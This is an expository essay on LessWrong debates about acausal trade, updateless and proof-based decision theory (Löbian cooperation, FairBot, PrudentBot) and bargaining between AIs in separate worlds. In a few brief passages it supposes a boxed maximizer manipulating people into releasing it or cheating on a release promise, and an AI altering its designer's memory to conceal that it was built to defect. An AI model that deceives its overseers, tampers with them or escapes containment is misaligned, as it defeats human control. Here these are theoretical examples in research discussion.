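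Much of Soares's argument is about bargaining with living people. Suppose they have a maximizer locked in a box and will release it in return for a promise of half the universe. They read as much of its code as they can, estimate a 50 per cent chance that it will keep its promise, and decide that a quarter of the universe on average is better than they can expect from the next AI. They would have released any maximizer whose code looked the same to them, including one that would break its promise, so the maximizer loses nothing by cheating. People who could reliably tell whether a maximizer would keep its promise would understand artificial minds well enough to build a friendly AI instead. Soares also thought that a real maximizer would manipulate people into releasing it long before any such deal.

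These points matter less to Nesov's example because a friendly AI does the checking, and it may be as good at reading a maximizer as the maximizer is at hiding. Soares's argument about the resources required does apply. Friendly agents elsewhere who want more flourishing civilizations can create them with the fewest resources in worlds they already control. To get one in the maximizer's world, they would have to compensate the maximizer for all the paperclips it gives up. If human values depend only on the total amount of good across all possible worlds, the friendly AI should therefore use its resources in its own world. It has reason to trade only if it specifically wants humanity to have something in the worlds that maximizers control. The square-root calculation assumed such a preference by taking the square root separately in each world.

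Soares also rejected simulations of Nelson's kind. He considered people who promise to run many copies of the maximizer later and give it 1 per cent of the universe if it spares them half. The number of copies makes no difference to an AI that maximizes paperclips, so it compares the whole universe with 51 per cent of it and takes everything. But these people offer resources the maximizer could have taken anyway, whereas Nesov's friendly AI gives up resources in a world where the maximizer would otherwise have had nothing.

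One of his critics later proposed a simulation case that avoids this. Two AIs with different goals learn that one of them is in a simulation run by aliens and the other is in the real world. The aliens will give the simulated AI ten real planets if it gives up a planet, but the real AI would get nothing in return for giving one up. An AI that can't tell which it is should give up the planet if its chance of being simulated is above 1 in 11.

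Soares denied that the chance would be anywhere near that high. The aliens don't know which AIs actually arise, so they must spread their simulations over an enormous number of plausible worlds. If they have N bits of uncertainty, a particular world is about 2 to the power of N times more likely to be real than to be one of their simulations. At four bits this factor is 16, so offering ten planets for one no longer works unless the aliens run many more simulations. The critic had argued that the simulations don't need to resemble the real world in detail as long as no AI inside them can tell that it is in a simulation. Another commenter, who gave an answer similar to Soares's, doubted that the AIs would be fooled, because an AI with a good prior should be able to tell whether it is the kind that would exist in the real world or only in a simulation.

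In the same debate, other participants restated Nesov's trade as insurance against extinction. Suppose humanity, in worlds where it survives, would spend a millionth of its resources to be rescued in worlds where it dies. Other civilizations make the same arrangement, and those that survive give the resources to the AIs that destroyed the rest. If only one civilization in a thousand survives and the AIs demand a thousand times the resources they use for the rescue, a trillionth of the universe is still left for each civilization that died. By an estimate Soares had used in 2022, that is about a trillion star systems.

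Soares doubted that the payments would be that large. Civilizations like ours may nearly all fail for the same reasons, which would leave few survivors to pay. The offer must also be better than the AI's other uses for its resources. Aliens trying to rescue us might also buy something that humans would not want. He thought it more likely that an AI would keep scans of human brains and sell them to aliens it met, which would not require trade between possible worlds.

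One reply used updateless reasoning to defend the insurance scheme. The replier took Soares to think there was about an 85 per cent chance that humanity's failure was already practically certain, in which case a friendly AI would have almost no resources in any branch of reality. An agent that knew this would not bother to trade with it. The replier thought that agents could instead use the 15 per cent they would have assigned before working out how hard it is to build a friendly AI. They would treat that difficulty like an uncomputed digit of pi and discount the friendly AI's offer accordingly. Because humans care so much about surviving at all, the friendly AI could accept a terrible exchange of resources, and the other side would still gain.

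The replier estimated a 30 per cent chance that some trade of this kind would let humanity survive an unfriendly AI to a substantial extent, if nothing easier saved humanity first. But the replier was unsure how strongly AIs built on Earth would come to follow updateless decision theory, and an AI that did not follow it would have no reason to keep its side of the trade.

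## How each side could know that the other will do its part

An AI also has no reason to keep its side of a trade if the other side would act the same way regardless. So in a deal without contact, each agent's action has to depend on the other's, and each agent needs reason to believe that the other's action depends on its own.

The Prisoner's Dilemma from the start of the discussion shows how strongly the other player's choice must depend on yours for cooperation to be worthwhile. Let a be the probability that the other player cooperates if you cooperate, and b the probability that it cooperates if you defect. Cooperating is worth 2a − (1 − a) on average and defecting is worth 3b, so you should cooperate if a − b is more than one third. If the other player becomes kinder to everybody, a and b rise by the same amount, so the difference stays the same. The threshold is also one third in the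 exchange between agents A and B in two possible futures, where each gives up 5 units in the hope of getting 15.

Yudkowsky made the same point in the comments under *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He wanted an AI that cooperates in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma only when its opponent's cooperation depends on the AI's.

Participants gave three reasons for believing in such dependence: the agents are copies or near copies, one can read or simulate the other's source code, or one can prove a theorem about it.

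For exact copies in the same situation, a is 1 and b is 0. But as one commenter pointed out, two AIs that run the same algorithm can still choose differently if they have different information. Near copies are also hard to recognise. In AXRP's *49* (2026), an interview about programs that read each other's code, the host Daniel Filan recalled a tournament in which many entrants cooperated if the opponent's code contained a particular string of characters. A program can contain the string and still defect. Filan thought the test didn't quite make sense on reflection, though it might be better than nothing for a program that can't do much computation.

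### Two designers with hidden programs

In Dai's problem about two AI designers, the AIs play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and cannot see each other's source code either. In the full version, they play it last, after each has faced puzzles such as Newcomb's problem on its own.

Dai later called the designers Alice and Bob. If Alice adds an exception that makes her AI defect in the last game, her score rises by 1 whatever Bob has done, and the same is true for Bob. Dai accepted that the designers would defect, but he disliked exceptions and wanted a decision theory that led to defection without one. He couldn't get this from TDT, because a TDT program defects only if it believes that its opponent doesn't run TDT or that their decisions are independent. If both designers use TDT, the first belief is false, and Dai didn't see how to justify the second.

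Dai's tentative answer was the rule "do what my creator would want me to do". The AI imagines that its creator had unlimited time and computing power to write a table listing the best output for every possible input. It then returns the entry for the input it has received. This AI pays in counterfactual mugging if its creator would have wanted that when writing the code, and it defects in the last game because its creator would. Dai conjectured that if the creator followed TDT, the AI would behave like a TDT program. He also saw that, if nobody can tell the two kinds of AI apart, an AI following his rule does at least as well as a TDT program in the same world, but a world full of such AIs does worse than a world full of TDT programs.

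Nesov responded that an AI needs both preferences and a powerful way of reasoning about how to satisfy them. An engineering program can do what a person would do with enormous time and patience, but only because the person can state the problem formally. People can't state their preferences formally, because their preferences are too large and nobody knows them explicitly. Programmers therefore have no ordinary way to combine the preferences in human minds with the powerful reasoning in computers, and "what my creator would want" stands for the part of the design that nobody can yet write. This is a serious objection to the rule as a design for an AI, but it doesn't remove Alice's incentive to defect.

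Dai argued for defection by considering a mixed population. Suppose a fraction f of all AIs run TDT, the rest always defect, and nobody can tell which is which. If the TDT programs cooperate, they average 2f − (1 − f), or 3f − 1, while the defectors average 3f. If the TDT programs defect, everyone gets 0. The TDT programs should therefore cooperate when f is above one third, even though the defectors will average 1 point more. Dai added that if defectors can use their winnings to gain more resources, f has to be close to 1 before cooperation is safe, because a single defector could end up with everything.

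He then applied this to an AI of alien origin. A TDT program with no information about the aliens has to estimate how many AI builders in the universe follow TDT. Dai thought evolution could not produce such builders, and he saw no reason for evolved minds to switch to TDT after discovering it. He concluded the program would probably defect. If he is right, most trades between possible worlds fail too, because the parties know even less about each other.

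Yudkowsky accepted that defectors would come out ahead in such a mixture, but he denied that the designers' decisions are independent. When Dai argued that nearly anyone would defect, he was predicting the output of programs he had never seen. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine watching three exchanges between alien civilizations in which both sides cooperated. He argued that Dai would expect cooperation in the fourth as well, even with no causal link between the civilizations. His reason was that different species tend to reason in similar ways, just as two calculators multiplying the same numbers get the same answer.

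This is a good reason to think that a correlation can exist without anyone reading source code. But Alice needs her decision to correlate with Bob's strongly enough to push a − b above one third. Dai described a designer who secretly rejects Yudkowsky's argument and builds a defector, which then alters the designer's memory to remove the evidence. Yudkowsky replied to a similar example that such a trick works only if it is rare and unpredictable. If many designers try it, TDT programs will predict it and defect. If so, cooperation lasts only while few designers reason as Dai did, and neither he nor Yudkowsky could say how many would.

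Dai eventually wrote that Cousin_it (Vladimir Slepnev) might be right and that they would have to settle the question with formal mathematics. The next year, Slepnev made progress on an easier version in which the programs can read each other's code.

### Why simulating each other does not work

If each program can read the other's source code, the obvious way for program A to predict program B's move is to run B. But B's move depends on A's, so B starts by running A. The simulated A then runs B, and so on, so neither program ever returns a move.

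A time limit makes the programs stop but doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each runs the other for up to a million steps, copies the move it sees, and defects if it sees none. Neither simulation finishes, because it would have to contain another million-step simulation, so both programs defect. If they instead cooperate when time runs out, they will cooperate with each other, but also with any program that wastes a million steps and then defects.

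A commenter under *Towards a New Decision Theory* had found a way to avoid the regress in Newcomb's problem. The program reads a description of the world in which Omega's prediction appears as an "oracle", a sealed component that always returns the program's own choice. The program substitutes each possible choice for the oracle, calculates the payoff and picks the choice with the highest one. It doesn't analyze how the oracle works, so the regress never starts. Dai asked how an AI that met Omega in real life would know to describe the situation this way. The method also doesn't carry over to trade, where the other party makes its own decision instead of repeating the program's.

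### Cooperation by proof

A program can avoid the regress by proving something about the other program without running it. You can prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even without adding up every pair. Slepnev's *AI cooperation in practice* (2010) applies this to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Program A knows its own source code and B's, and does the following:

1. It generates every possible proof up to some enormous length and checks each one.
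2. If it finds a proof that A and B return the same value, it returns 1, which means "cooperate".
3. If the search ends without such a proof, it returns 0, which means "defect".

B works similarly, though its proof system and length limit may differ. Both searches end, because there are finitely many proofs to check and each check takes a finite time. Slepnev meant this as a formal version of Yudkowsky's condition for cooperating. He wanted it to work between very different programs, such as a human-made AI and an alien one, where CliqueBot would not cooperate.

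It isn't obvious what the two programs will return, because two outcomes are self-consistent. A proof may exist, in which case both programs find it and cooperate, or there may be no proof, in which case both defect.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, rules out the second outcome if the length limits are large enough. The theorem states that if a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", it can also prove S itself. The system can therefore prove the "if" statement only for statements it can also prove, which is surprising because one might expect a sensible system to prove it for every S.

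In Slepnev's case, S is the statement that A and B return the same value. His wiki page, Cousin it's *AI cooperation in practice*, gives the full argument in twelve steps that follow the proof of Löb's theorem. In the shorter version below, "provable" means that both programs' proof systems can prove the statement. The argument uses a self-referential sentence L: "If L is provable, then S is true." The diagonal lemma, a standard result, guarantees that such a sentence exists.

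1. If S is provable, then S is true, because both programs will find a proof, return 1 and so match. Anyone can verify this by reading their code.
2. Suppose L is provable. Since L is the sentence "if L is provable, then S is true", that conditional is provable.
3. If L is provable, it is also provable that L is provable, because one can write out the check of L's proof as a longer proof.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give a proof of S. So if L is provable, S is provable.
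5. By step 1, it follows that if L is provable, S is true.
6. But that is L itself. We have just proved L, so L is provable.
7. By step 4, S is provable too. Each program finds a proof of S and cooperates.

Neither program has to assume that the other will cooperate. The first step of the argument requires only a conditional statement, which is true because of how the programs' code uses proofs.

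Real programs search only up to a limit, so Slepnev had to attach a length limit to every use of "provable". The difficult part is step 6, where the proof of L must be shorter than the limit stated in L. A commenter asked whether this might be impossible. Slepnev had only a rough argument that it was possible: the proof's length depends on how many symbols it takes to write the limit, and an enormous number can be written in a few symbols. He had been studying the subject for four days and warned that his proof was probably wrong or incomplete. Later work supplied a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed, so the general idea still holds.

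The method is far too slow to use as written. Slepnev guessed that the required proof would have a length of about 10,000, so a program checking every shorter candidate would have to try about 2 to the power of 10,000 of them. Another commenter estimated that a computer the size of the universe could search only to a length of about 500. A program could use shortcuts to find the proof sooner, but if its opponent always defects, no such proof exists and the program has to complete the whole search.

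### What the program does against other opponents

A reader noticed an apparent contradiction when B always defects. If A also defects, A and B return the same value, and it seems that A could prove this and would then cooperate.

Slepnev agreed that an outsider can prove that A defects. If A cooperated, it would have found a proof that its value matches B's, even though A returned 1 and B returned 0. A's proof system would then have proved something false. So if the system proves only truths, A defects. But A can't use this argument, which assumes that the system is reliable. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The two values match, but A defects because it can't prove that they do.

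Several commenters confused what is true with what A can prove. One proposed that just before returning 0, A should notice that B must be about to return 0 as well, and A should then return 1 instead. Slepnev replied that A would then cooperate with every opponent, including those that always defect.

LaVictoire, Yudkowsky and others later developed the idea in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Their FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, which is simpler than trying to prove that the moves match. By Löb's theorem, two FairBots cooperate even if different people wrote them differently. No opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only when it has proved that the other side will.

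However, FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, even though it would gain more by defecting. PrudentBot, another program in that work, also requires proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. Unconditional cooperators fail this test, so PrudentBot defects against them. It still cooperates with FairBot and with another PrudentBot.

| Opponent | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
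|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact copy of itself** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| **Same design, written differently** | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| **Always cooperates** | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| **Always defects** | Defects | Defects | Defects |

PrudentBot is the closest of the three to what Yudkowsky wanted. The results also support the first premise of Dai's argument for a single compromise, that agents who know each other's source code should cooperate. A designer still has to choose to write such a program, but has a good reason to when the other program can read its code, because Alice could no longer keep her exception secret.

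### Agents that have only a prior about each other

All these programs receive their opponent's exact source code. *loebian cooperation version 2*, a 2012 restatement, makes this a rule of the game by having each player submit a program that takes the other program's code as input. Agents in separate possible worlds don't receive each other's code. The friendly AI has only a probability distribution over the maximizers that people might have built, and the maximizer has only a distribution over friendly AIs.

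FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. It can't prove this about an unknown program, because some of the programs it considers possible would defect. Two FairBots that each know only that the other is probably a FairBot will therefore both defect.

An agent could act on probabilities instead of requiring proof. Suppose A believes with probability r that B's choice will match its own, and that otherwise B's choice is independent of A's. Then a − b equals r, and A should cooperate if r is above one third. B has to reach a similar conclusion about A, and each has to expect the other to reach it. This brings back the disagreement between Dai and Yudkowsky, with r in place of the share of AI builders who follow TDT. Acting on probabilities also requires a way to assign them to what an unknown program will compute, which Dai had left as a placeholder in his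 decision theory.

One commenter in the 2009 thread was more hopeful, arguing that merely knowing another player exists creates some logical dependence between the two players, and that this differs only in degree from knowing the player well. The commenter admitted that how to use such a "minuscule amount of dependence" was another question. That is the main question for trade, because a dependence below the threshold gives neither side a reason to act.

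Dai had worried that AIs meeting in space could present each other with perfectly faked evidence about their code. Separate worlds remove this danger, because an agent in another world can't present any evidence, so A relies only on its own reasoning about which agents are likely to exist there. But nobody can correct A's mistakes either. The friendly AI would treat a real maximizer with an unusual exception in its code the same as an ordinary one, as long as such exceptions are rare.

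### When better prediction leaves an agent worse off

So far the obstacle has been that the agents can't predict each other well enough. In May 2011, Slepnev published a problem, originally Drescher's and known as "agent simulates predictor", in which an agent does badly because it predicts too well.

This is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has much less computing power than the agent. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it understands in general terms how the agent makes decisions. The agent can simulate the predictor completely.

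The agent decides in roughly the way Slepnev had described in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). It looks for proofs about how much each possible act will get it, then chooses the act with the best proven result. Slepnev had warned that an agent that tried to reason about another agent this way would "fail miserably".

Here the agent simulates the predictor and learns that box B contains a fixed amount, $X. It can now prove that taking box B alone yields $X and taking both yields $(X + 1,000), so it takes both. The predictor can foresee this without knowing the details, because the same reasoning applies whatever X is. It therefore leaves box B empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't run the simulation might have treated box B's contents as depending on its choice, taken box B alone and received $1,000,000.

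The predictor correctly predicts that the agent will take both boxes, the agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the agent takes both. The problem is therefore consistent, although a commenter thought it contradicted itself because it seemed to require the predictor to be both right and wrong.

Greater computing power doesn't always cause this failure. In a later formal model, an agent whose axioms are strong enough to prove that the predictor's proofs are reliable can also prove that the box will be full if and only if it takes that box alone. It therefore takes only that box and finds it full. If the predictor has the stronger axioms and the agent's only advantage is more time to search for proofs, the agent takes both boxes and finds one empty.

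The same difficulty appears when both parties have something to gain. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a game in which a person and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to no more than 10, each player gets their own number in dollars. The person doesn't know in detail how UDT works but has heard that the agent predicts very well, so they write 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, which is the best it can do against a 9. The person gets $9 and the agent gets $1, even though the person could not have predicted the agent's move by simulation.

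One proposed remedy is for the agent to choose its policy after only a little reasoning and then keep to it, whatever it works out later. The same step would let Dai's agent pay Omega after computing the digit of pi. An agent that had settled on refusing any offer below 5 would write 5 even after predicting a 9, and a person who expected that would write 5 too. But if the agent stops reasoning too early, it may choose its policy without understanding whom it is dealing with. According to one later post listed in LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor*, selecting policies solves most such problems. Another is about whether the problem is fair.

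Nesov's trade can fail in the same way. Suppose the friendly AI can simulate the maximizer completely and finds that it will spare humanity. If the friendly AI then treats this as settled, it can keep its whole world for human values and lose nothing. A maximizer that knows the friendly AI would reason this way will not spare humanity, even if it cannot simulate the friendly AI.

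## Finding partners and dividing the gains

Nesov's maximizer and friendly AI share most of their history, so each starts with some idea of what the other would be like. In *Open Thread June 2010, Part 3* (2010), forum members considered trade on a much larger scale. Carl Shulman suggested that getting all of the reachable universe might not be a hundred times better for humanity than getting 1 per cent of it, since extra resources may add less and less value.

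One participant answered that it would be, because a friendly AI with more resources has more to offer AIs in other possible worlds. On this view, returns diminish within each world but not across worlds, because an expected utility maximizer adds up the value it gets in each. Suppose there are 100 equally likely worlds, and the value of a share of any one of them is the square root of that share. One per cent of a world is then worth 0.1 and a whole world is worth 1, ten times as much. But an AI that could exchange its whole world for 1 per cent of all 100 would get 100 × 0.1 = 10, a hundred times the value of 1 per cent of one world. The participant also suspected that some possible worlds are far richer than ours and that agents there would give a small share of their world for a large share of ours, in which case most of what humanity ever achieves might come from trade.

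Nesov suggested that a friendly AI should use its own world to trade for whatever humans value, in whichever worlds can produce it most efficiently. Friendly AIs would supply the means to trade for what humans value, and unfriendly ones would add to the total wealth of the worlds. Every agent would have something to trade, because no stronger agent could seize its world from outside.

### How partners find each other

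Dai agreed, if such trade was possible at all, but he worried about the "combinatorial explosion" of potential partners and asked how they would find each other. If forty yes-or-no questions are enough to describe an agent's values and how it makes decisions, there are about 1.1 trillion kinds of agent, and two partners would have to pick each other out from among them.

Nesov replied that people already cope with this problem when they plan for the future. They can't identify each valuable future in advance, but they can choose actions that lead to good consequences "in bulk". A driver puts on a seat belt without knowing which possible accident it might matter in. Nesov expected trade to work similarly. An agent usually wouldn't know whom it was trading with, but it could estimate that its actions helped on balance.

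The commenter JoshuaZ asked whether the set of future worlds with high measure, meaning those with most of the weight, wasn't a lot smaller. Nesov conceded that his analogy was bad and wrote, "I no longer endorse the position that global acausal trade is probably feasible", though he still thought that its theoretical possibility was a stable conclusion. The date of this reply is uncertain, but he may have written it well after the rest of the exchange, since he treats his June 2010 position as one he used to hold.

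Another weakness of the analogy is that a seat belt works in much the same way in most accidents, whereas what an agent offers in trade is useful only to agents that want it. Paperclips, for example, are worthless to a staple maximizer. An agent that trades in bulk must therefore divide what it offers among many goals, some of which may not be held by any agent that gives something in return.

A simple model gives an idea of how much this matters. In this model, a thousand agents in equally likely worlds are willing to trade. None can tell exactly what the others want, so each divides its world equally among a long list of goals that includes its own and those of the other 999. Without trade, each agent would keep its whole world, which it values at 1.

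| Goals on the list | Value to each agent if value is the square root of resources | Value to each agent if value is linear in resources |
|---|---|---|
| **1,000** | 31.6 | 1 |
| **100,000** | 3.2 | 0.01 |
| **1,000,000** | 1 | 0.001 |
| **10,000,000** | 0.3 | 0.0001 |

Agents with strongly diminishing returns can waste 99 per cent of the resources they give to other agents' goals and still gain from the trade. Agents with linear values break even at best, when the list is perfect, and lose on every listed goal that no trader holds. The model also favours trade by assuming that every trader's goal is on every list and that all thousand agents contribute. It supports something close to Nesov's later position, because bulk trade is possible in the model but worthwhile only if the agents can narrow down the possibilities a great deal.

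### Why efficiency does not settle the split

Agents that have found each other still have to agree on terms. Dai had asked, under *Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, about a rule for working out a compromise from the agents' probabilities, preferences and resources. Everyone might have to accept this rule without discussion.

Usually more than one deal would make everyone better off without waste. *Two person fair division* uses the example of a cake that is half chocolate and half white. You and your sibling each start with a quarter of a cake of each kind. You like chocolate twice as much as white, while your sibling likes white three times as much as chocolate. To each of you, a whole cake of your less preferred kind is worth 1.

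| Division | Value to you | Value to your sibling |
|---|---|---|
| **No exchange** | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| **Your sibling gets all the white and an eighth of a cake of chocolate** | 0.75 | 1.63 |
| **You get all the chocolate, your sibling all the white** | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| **You get all the chocolate and a sixth of a cake of white** | 1.17 | 1.00 |

The last three divisions, and all the divisions between them, are efficient, meaning that no further exchange could help one of you without hurting the other. Compared with no exchange, each makes at least one of you better off and neither worse off. Which one you reach depends on what you know about your sibling's tastes and how well you bargain.

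Bargaining theory offers rules for choosing one division of the gains, starting from a default point, which is what each side gets without a deal. According to *Gains from trade*, a later post on the forum, the default is clear when two parties can only exchange goods, because each would otherwise produce only for itself. Agents in separate worlds look like a good example, if nobody makes threats.

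INET's *Thirteen ways to split a cake* lists conditions that economists place on such rules. The result should be efficient, and agents in identical positions should gain equally. The result also shouldn't depend on the zero point or units used to measure anyone's utility. The mathematician John Nash added a condition about ignoring options that nobody would have chosen, and showed that only one rule meets all of these conditions. That rule is to maximise the product of the two gains. For the cake, this means you take all the chocolate and your sibling takes all the white, so the gains are 0.25 and 0.50.

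The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule replaces Nash's extra condition with another plausible one, and gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. You could have gained at most 0.42 and your sibling 0.63, so this rule favours you slightly more than Nash's does. You also get about a thirty-sixth of a cake's worth of white, which makes your share worth 1.03 to you and your sibling's worth 1.42 to them. The difference is small here, but two agents that can't talk have no way to decide which rule to use.

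Even when everyone accepts that the parties are in the same position, being unable to communicate can leave them worse off. The forum's wiki article *Acausal trade* describes a game in which a player wins a billion dollars only by being the only one to ask for it. If twenty players all reason alike, each does best by asking with a probability of one in twenty. The chance that exactly one asks is then about 38 per cent, so usually nobody wins. If the players could talk, they could draw lots to ensure that one of them won.

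Agents with different ideas of fairness may still be able to make a deal. A commenter under *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness* considered agents that will accept less than they think fair, but only on terms that leave the other side with less as well. The commenter reasoned that each would get almost the share the other considered fair for it. If you favoured the Kalai-Smorodinsky division and your sibling favoured Nash's, you would get about 1.00 and your sibling about 1.42, a little less than the cake could have provided. However, each agent would also have to predict what the other considers fair, without ever meeting it.

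### Weights from probability and control

Nesov had suggested weighting an AI's preferences by the probability that someone could have launched it. This is attractive for agents that can't negotiate, because they might each estimate the probability independently. But the suggestion has several possible meanings, which lead to very different deals.

In the earlier illustration, the friendly AI had a 10 per cent chance of existing and value was the square root of resources. Both sides gained if human values got the same share of both worlds and that share was between 1 and 19 per cent. All these deals are efficient.

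| Rule | Human share of each world | Value to humans | Value to the maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No trade** | – | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| **Multiply each side's utility by its probability and maximise the sum** | 1.2% | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| **Maximise the product of the gains** | 8.4% | 0.29 | 0.96 |
| **Give each side a share equal to its probability** | 10% | 0.32 | 0.95 |

"Weight the preferences by probability" could describe either the second row or the last, although one gives humans eight times as much as the other. The second row also depends on the units. Halving the numbers used for the maximizer's utility changes nothing about what it wants, but the same rule would then give humans 4.7 per cent. The condition about units is meant to exclude this kind of arbitrariness.

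Nesov's other suggestion, weighting agents by their control over the world, can give the opposite result. If the friendly AI's world had 81 times the resources of the maximizer's, its expected control would be 0.1 × 81 = 8.1 units against the maximizer's 0.9. Human values would then get 90 per cent of the weight, compared with 10 per cent when weighted by probability. A fair rule may still be possible, but Dai had asked for one that agents could adopt without discussion, and these proposals leave them with several to choose from.

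### Paperclips, staples and a digit of pi

The weights also depend on what the agents know when they make the deal. Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) explores this with a thought experiment in which you wake up as a paperclip maximizer. Omega tells you that it has calculated the millionth digit of pi and that, because the digit is odd, it has given you control of a universe that can produce either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. If the digit had been even, it would have given a staple maximizer control of a universe that could produce either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples. You check the calculation and confirm that the digit is odd.

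A staple maximizer then asks you to hand over control. It argues that before you knew the digit, you would have wanted to commit to a deal in which whichever of you got control would give it to the other.

| | If the digit is odd | If the digit is even | Expected paperclips before you know the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each keeps control** | 10^10 paperclips | 10^10 staples | 0.5 × 10^10 |
| **Each hands over control** | 10^20 staples | 10^20 paperclips | 0.5 × 10^20 |

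The staple maximizer's expectations are the same, with staples in place of paperclips. Before either of you knows the digit, the deal makes both of you ten billion times better off in expectation. Once you know the digit is odd, keeping control gets you 10^10 paperclips and handing it over gets you none.

With an ordinary coin, this would be the exchange between agents A and B in two possible futures, and an updateless agent would accept it if it expected the other side to do the same. The digit of pi, however, could not have been even, so the world in which the staple maximizer would have repaid you is mathematically impossible.

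#### Keeping control

One commenter argued that the paperclip maximizer should keep control because both agents can know the digit of pi. Agents in different possible worlds can settle on a joint strategy by ignoring whatever differs between them, such as a coin toss that lands heads in one world and tails in the other. They don't have to ignore the digit, since anyone in any world can calculate it and get the same answer. The two maximizers can therefore use it when they choose their strategy. From it, they can work out that only the paperclip maximizer ever has control, so the staple maximizer has nothing to offer.

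The commenter distinguished between observations, from which you learn where you are, and abstract facts, from which you can learn what exists. After you see a coin land tails, the world where it landed heads still deserves as much consideration as before, but learning that the digit is odd shows that there was never a world where it was even.

The reply supposed that Omega describes the whole arrangement before you can calculate the digit, and offers to replace you with an AI that will later hand over control. By your own estimate, accepting gives you an even chance of 10^20 paperclips and refusing gives you an even chance of 10^10, so it is hard to see why you would refuse. But accepting means giving up a decision theory under which you would keep control. Forum members had rejected causal decision theory on the same grounds, that an AI following it would rewrite itself.

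The commenter first answered that an agent should delay the choice until it had worked out the digit, but this doesn't help if Omega's offer expires before then. The commenter then admitted to being confused. Learning the digit seems to make the agents worse off whatever the digit is, because it removes the only reason anyone had to hand over control. The commenter compared this to "agent simulates predictor", where an agent also does badly by taking too much into account.

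The commenter next suggested that there was nothing strange about it. Only the agent that loses Omega's lottery can receive the 10^20 units, and only the winner can provide them. A winner that knows it has won is in a stronger position and has no reason to provide them, so the loser receives none. The commenter soon withdrew this suggestion too. It explains why informed agents fail to make the deal, but gives no reason to think they are choosing well.

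#### Handing over control

A forum member who had discussed the problem with Dai gave an argument for honouring the deal. It uses counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi in place of the coin, so that Omega asks for money only if the digit is odd:

1. A good decision theory does whatever it would have committed itself to doing.
2. Making a commitment is like writing a program that will act for you later.
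3. Suppose you write such a program before you can calculate the digit, although the program itself will be able to.
4. All you have to decide is whether it pays when Omega asks.
5. That is the same as deciding whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is even and loses $100 if it is odd.
6. If you give each result a probability of one half, the bet is worth $4,950, so the program should pay even after it has calculated the digit.

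An objector thought that step 4 left out an option, since the program could calculate the digit and act on the result. But Omega asks for money only if the digit is odd, so a program that is asked already knows the digit is odd and can only choose whether to pay. The objector accepted this and concluded that the program should refuse, because the request proves that the winning side of the bet doesn't exist. The two sides still disagreed about whether to judge the request by what the programmer knew or by what the request reveals.

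Another objection was that no consistent set of probabilities can assign certainty to the axioms of arithmetic and still give the digit an even chance, because the axioms determine the digit. The reply was that an even chance is reasonable for someone who hasn't calculated the digit. The argument's author allowed that it might only show that probabilities are a strange way to represent logical uncertainty.

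Some participants argued for handing over control without appealing to impossible worlds. About half of all such digits are even, so an agent that always hands over control does well if many Omegas use many different digits. In a large universe, there may also be cases where a staple maximizer has control and a paperclip maximizer asks for it. The defender of keeping control replied that this changes the problem, because an agent that keeps control gets the most from this universe, and dividing up all such universes together is a separate task. Both sides agreed that an agent should hand over control to the extent that it can't isolate its case from the others.

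Whether you have an ordinary reason to cooperate therefore depends on how Omega picks the digit. If it chose the digit's position by a quantum coin toss, the staple maximizer may really have control in another branch, which gives you such a reason. You don't have that reason if Omega searched for an odd digit because it wanted you to have control.

#### How much to forget

Dai asked how far the staple maximizer's reasoning should go. If you must act as though you didn't know the millionth digit of pi, must you also honour deals you would have made if you hadn't known the first digit, or that 1 + 1 = 2?

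One answer was to set the limit at what the AI's programmer knew. A programmer who knew the first digit but not the millionth would commit the AI only to deals about the millionth. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a follow-up from March 2012, frames the question this way, in terms of the algorithm you would write while you were still uncertain. A commenter on the post took this to mean that the AI needs a fixed "logical prior" over mathematical statements, expressing how much its creator happened to care about each logical possibility.

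This gives a definite stopping point, but two AIs with the same goals could act differently because their programmers knew different things, as in MBlume's marble case. The staple maximizer also has to make the same deal, so its programmer must have been ignorant of the same facts as your programmer. You would then have to work out whether the staple maximizer would have paid you in a mathematically impossible world. One commenter asked whether this was any harder than working out what Omega would have done in the impossible world where it pays.

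Dai gave a practical version in which two people are building an AI together but want different things from it. They don't yet know how powerful it will be or how efficiently it will serve each goal. They could fix the weights on their utility functions now, although the weights would probably look wrong once they knew more. They could instead give the AI both functions and have it apply a bargaining rule later. Waiting protects each of them from a bad surprise, but it rules out bets that both would have welcomed before they knew more. Dai and the commenter who had changed positions both ended the discussion unsure what to do.

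### One utility function for everyone

In June 2012, a forum member who had discussed acausal trade at a LessWrong meetup in Seattle asked what was wrong with this argument. The universe is large, and most civilizations are too far apart to meet. Many of them build AIs that follow something like UDT or TDT. Each AI estimates what the others want and trades with them. Since there are so many others, it bargains away most of its influence over its own region, and its original goals make little difference to what it does. All the AIs therefore act on one combined utility function.

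This is close to the global compromise Dai had described in 2009, except that the traders are in one universe. They don't have to care about worlds they know to be unreal, but they still have to find out what the others want. The questioner suggested that an AI could predict which planets exist and how life would evolve on them. A sceptic doubted that such predictions would identify goals specific enough to act on, when an AI has direct evidence only of what its own makers want. The questioner replied that a set of goals with a one in a thousand chance of arising might belong to a million AIs if it did arise, giving an expected total of a thousand. The sceptic answered that these numbers had no basis.

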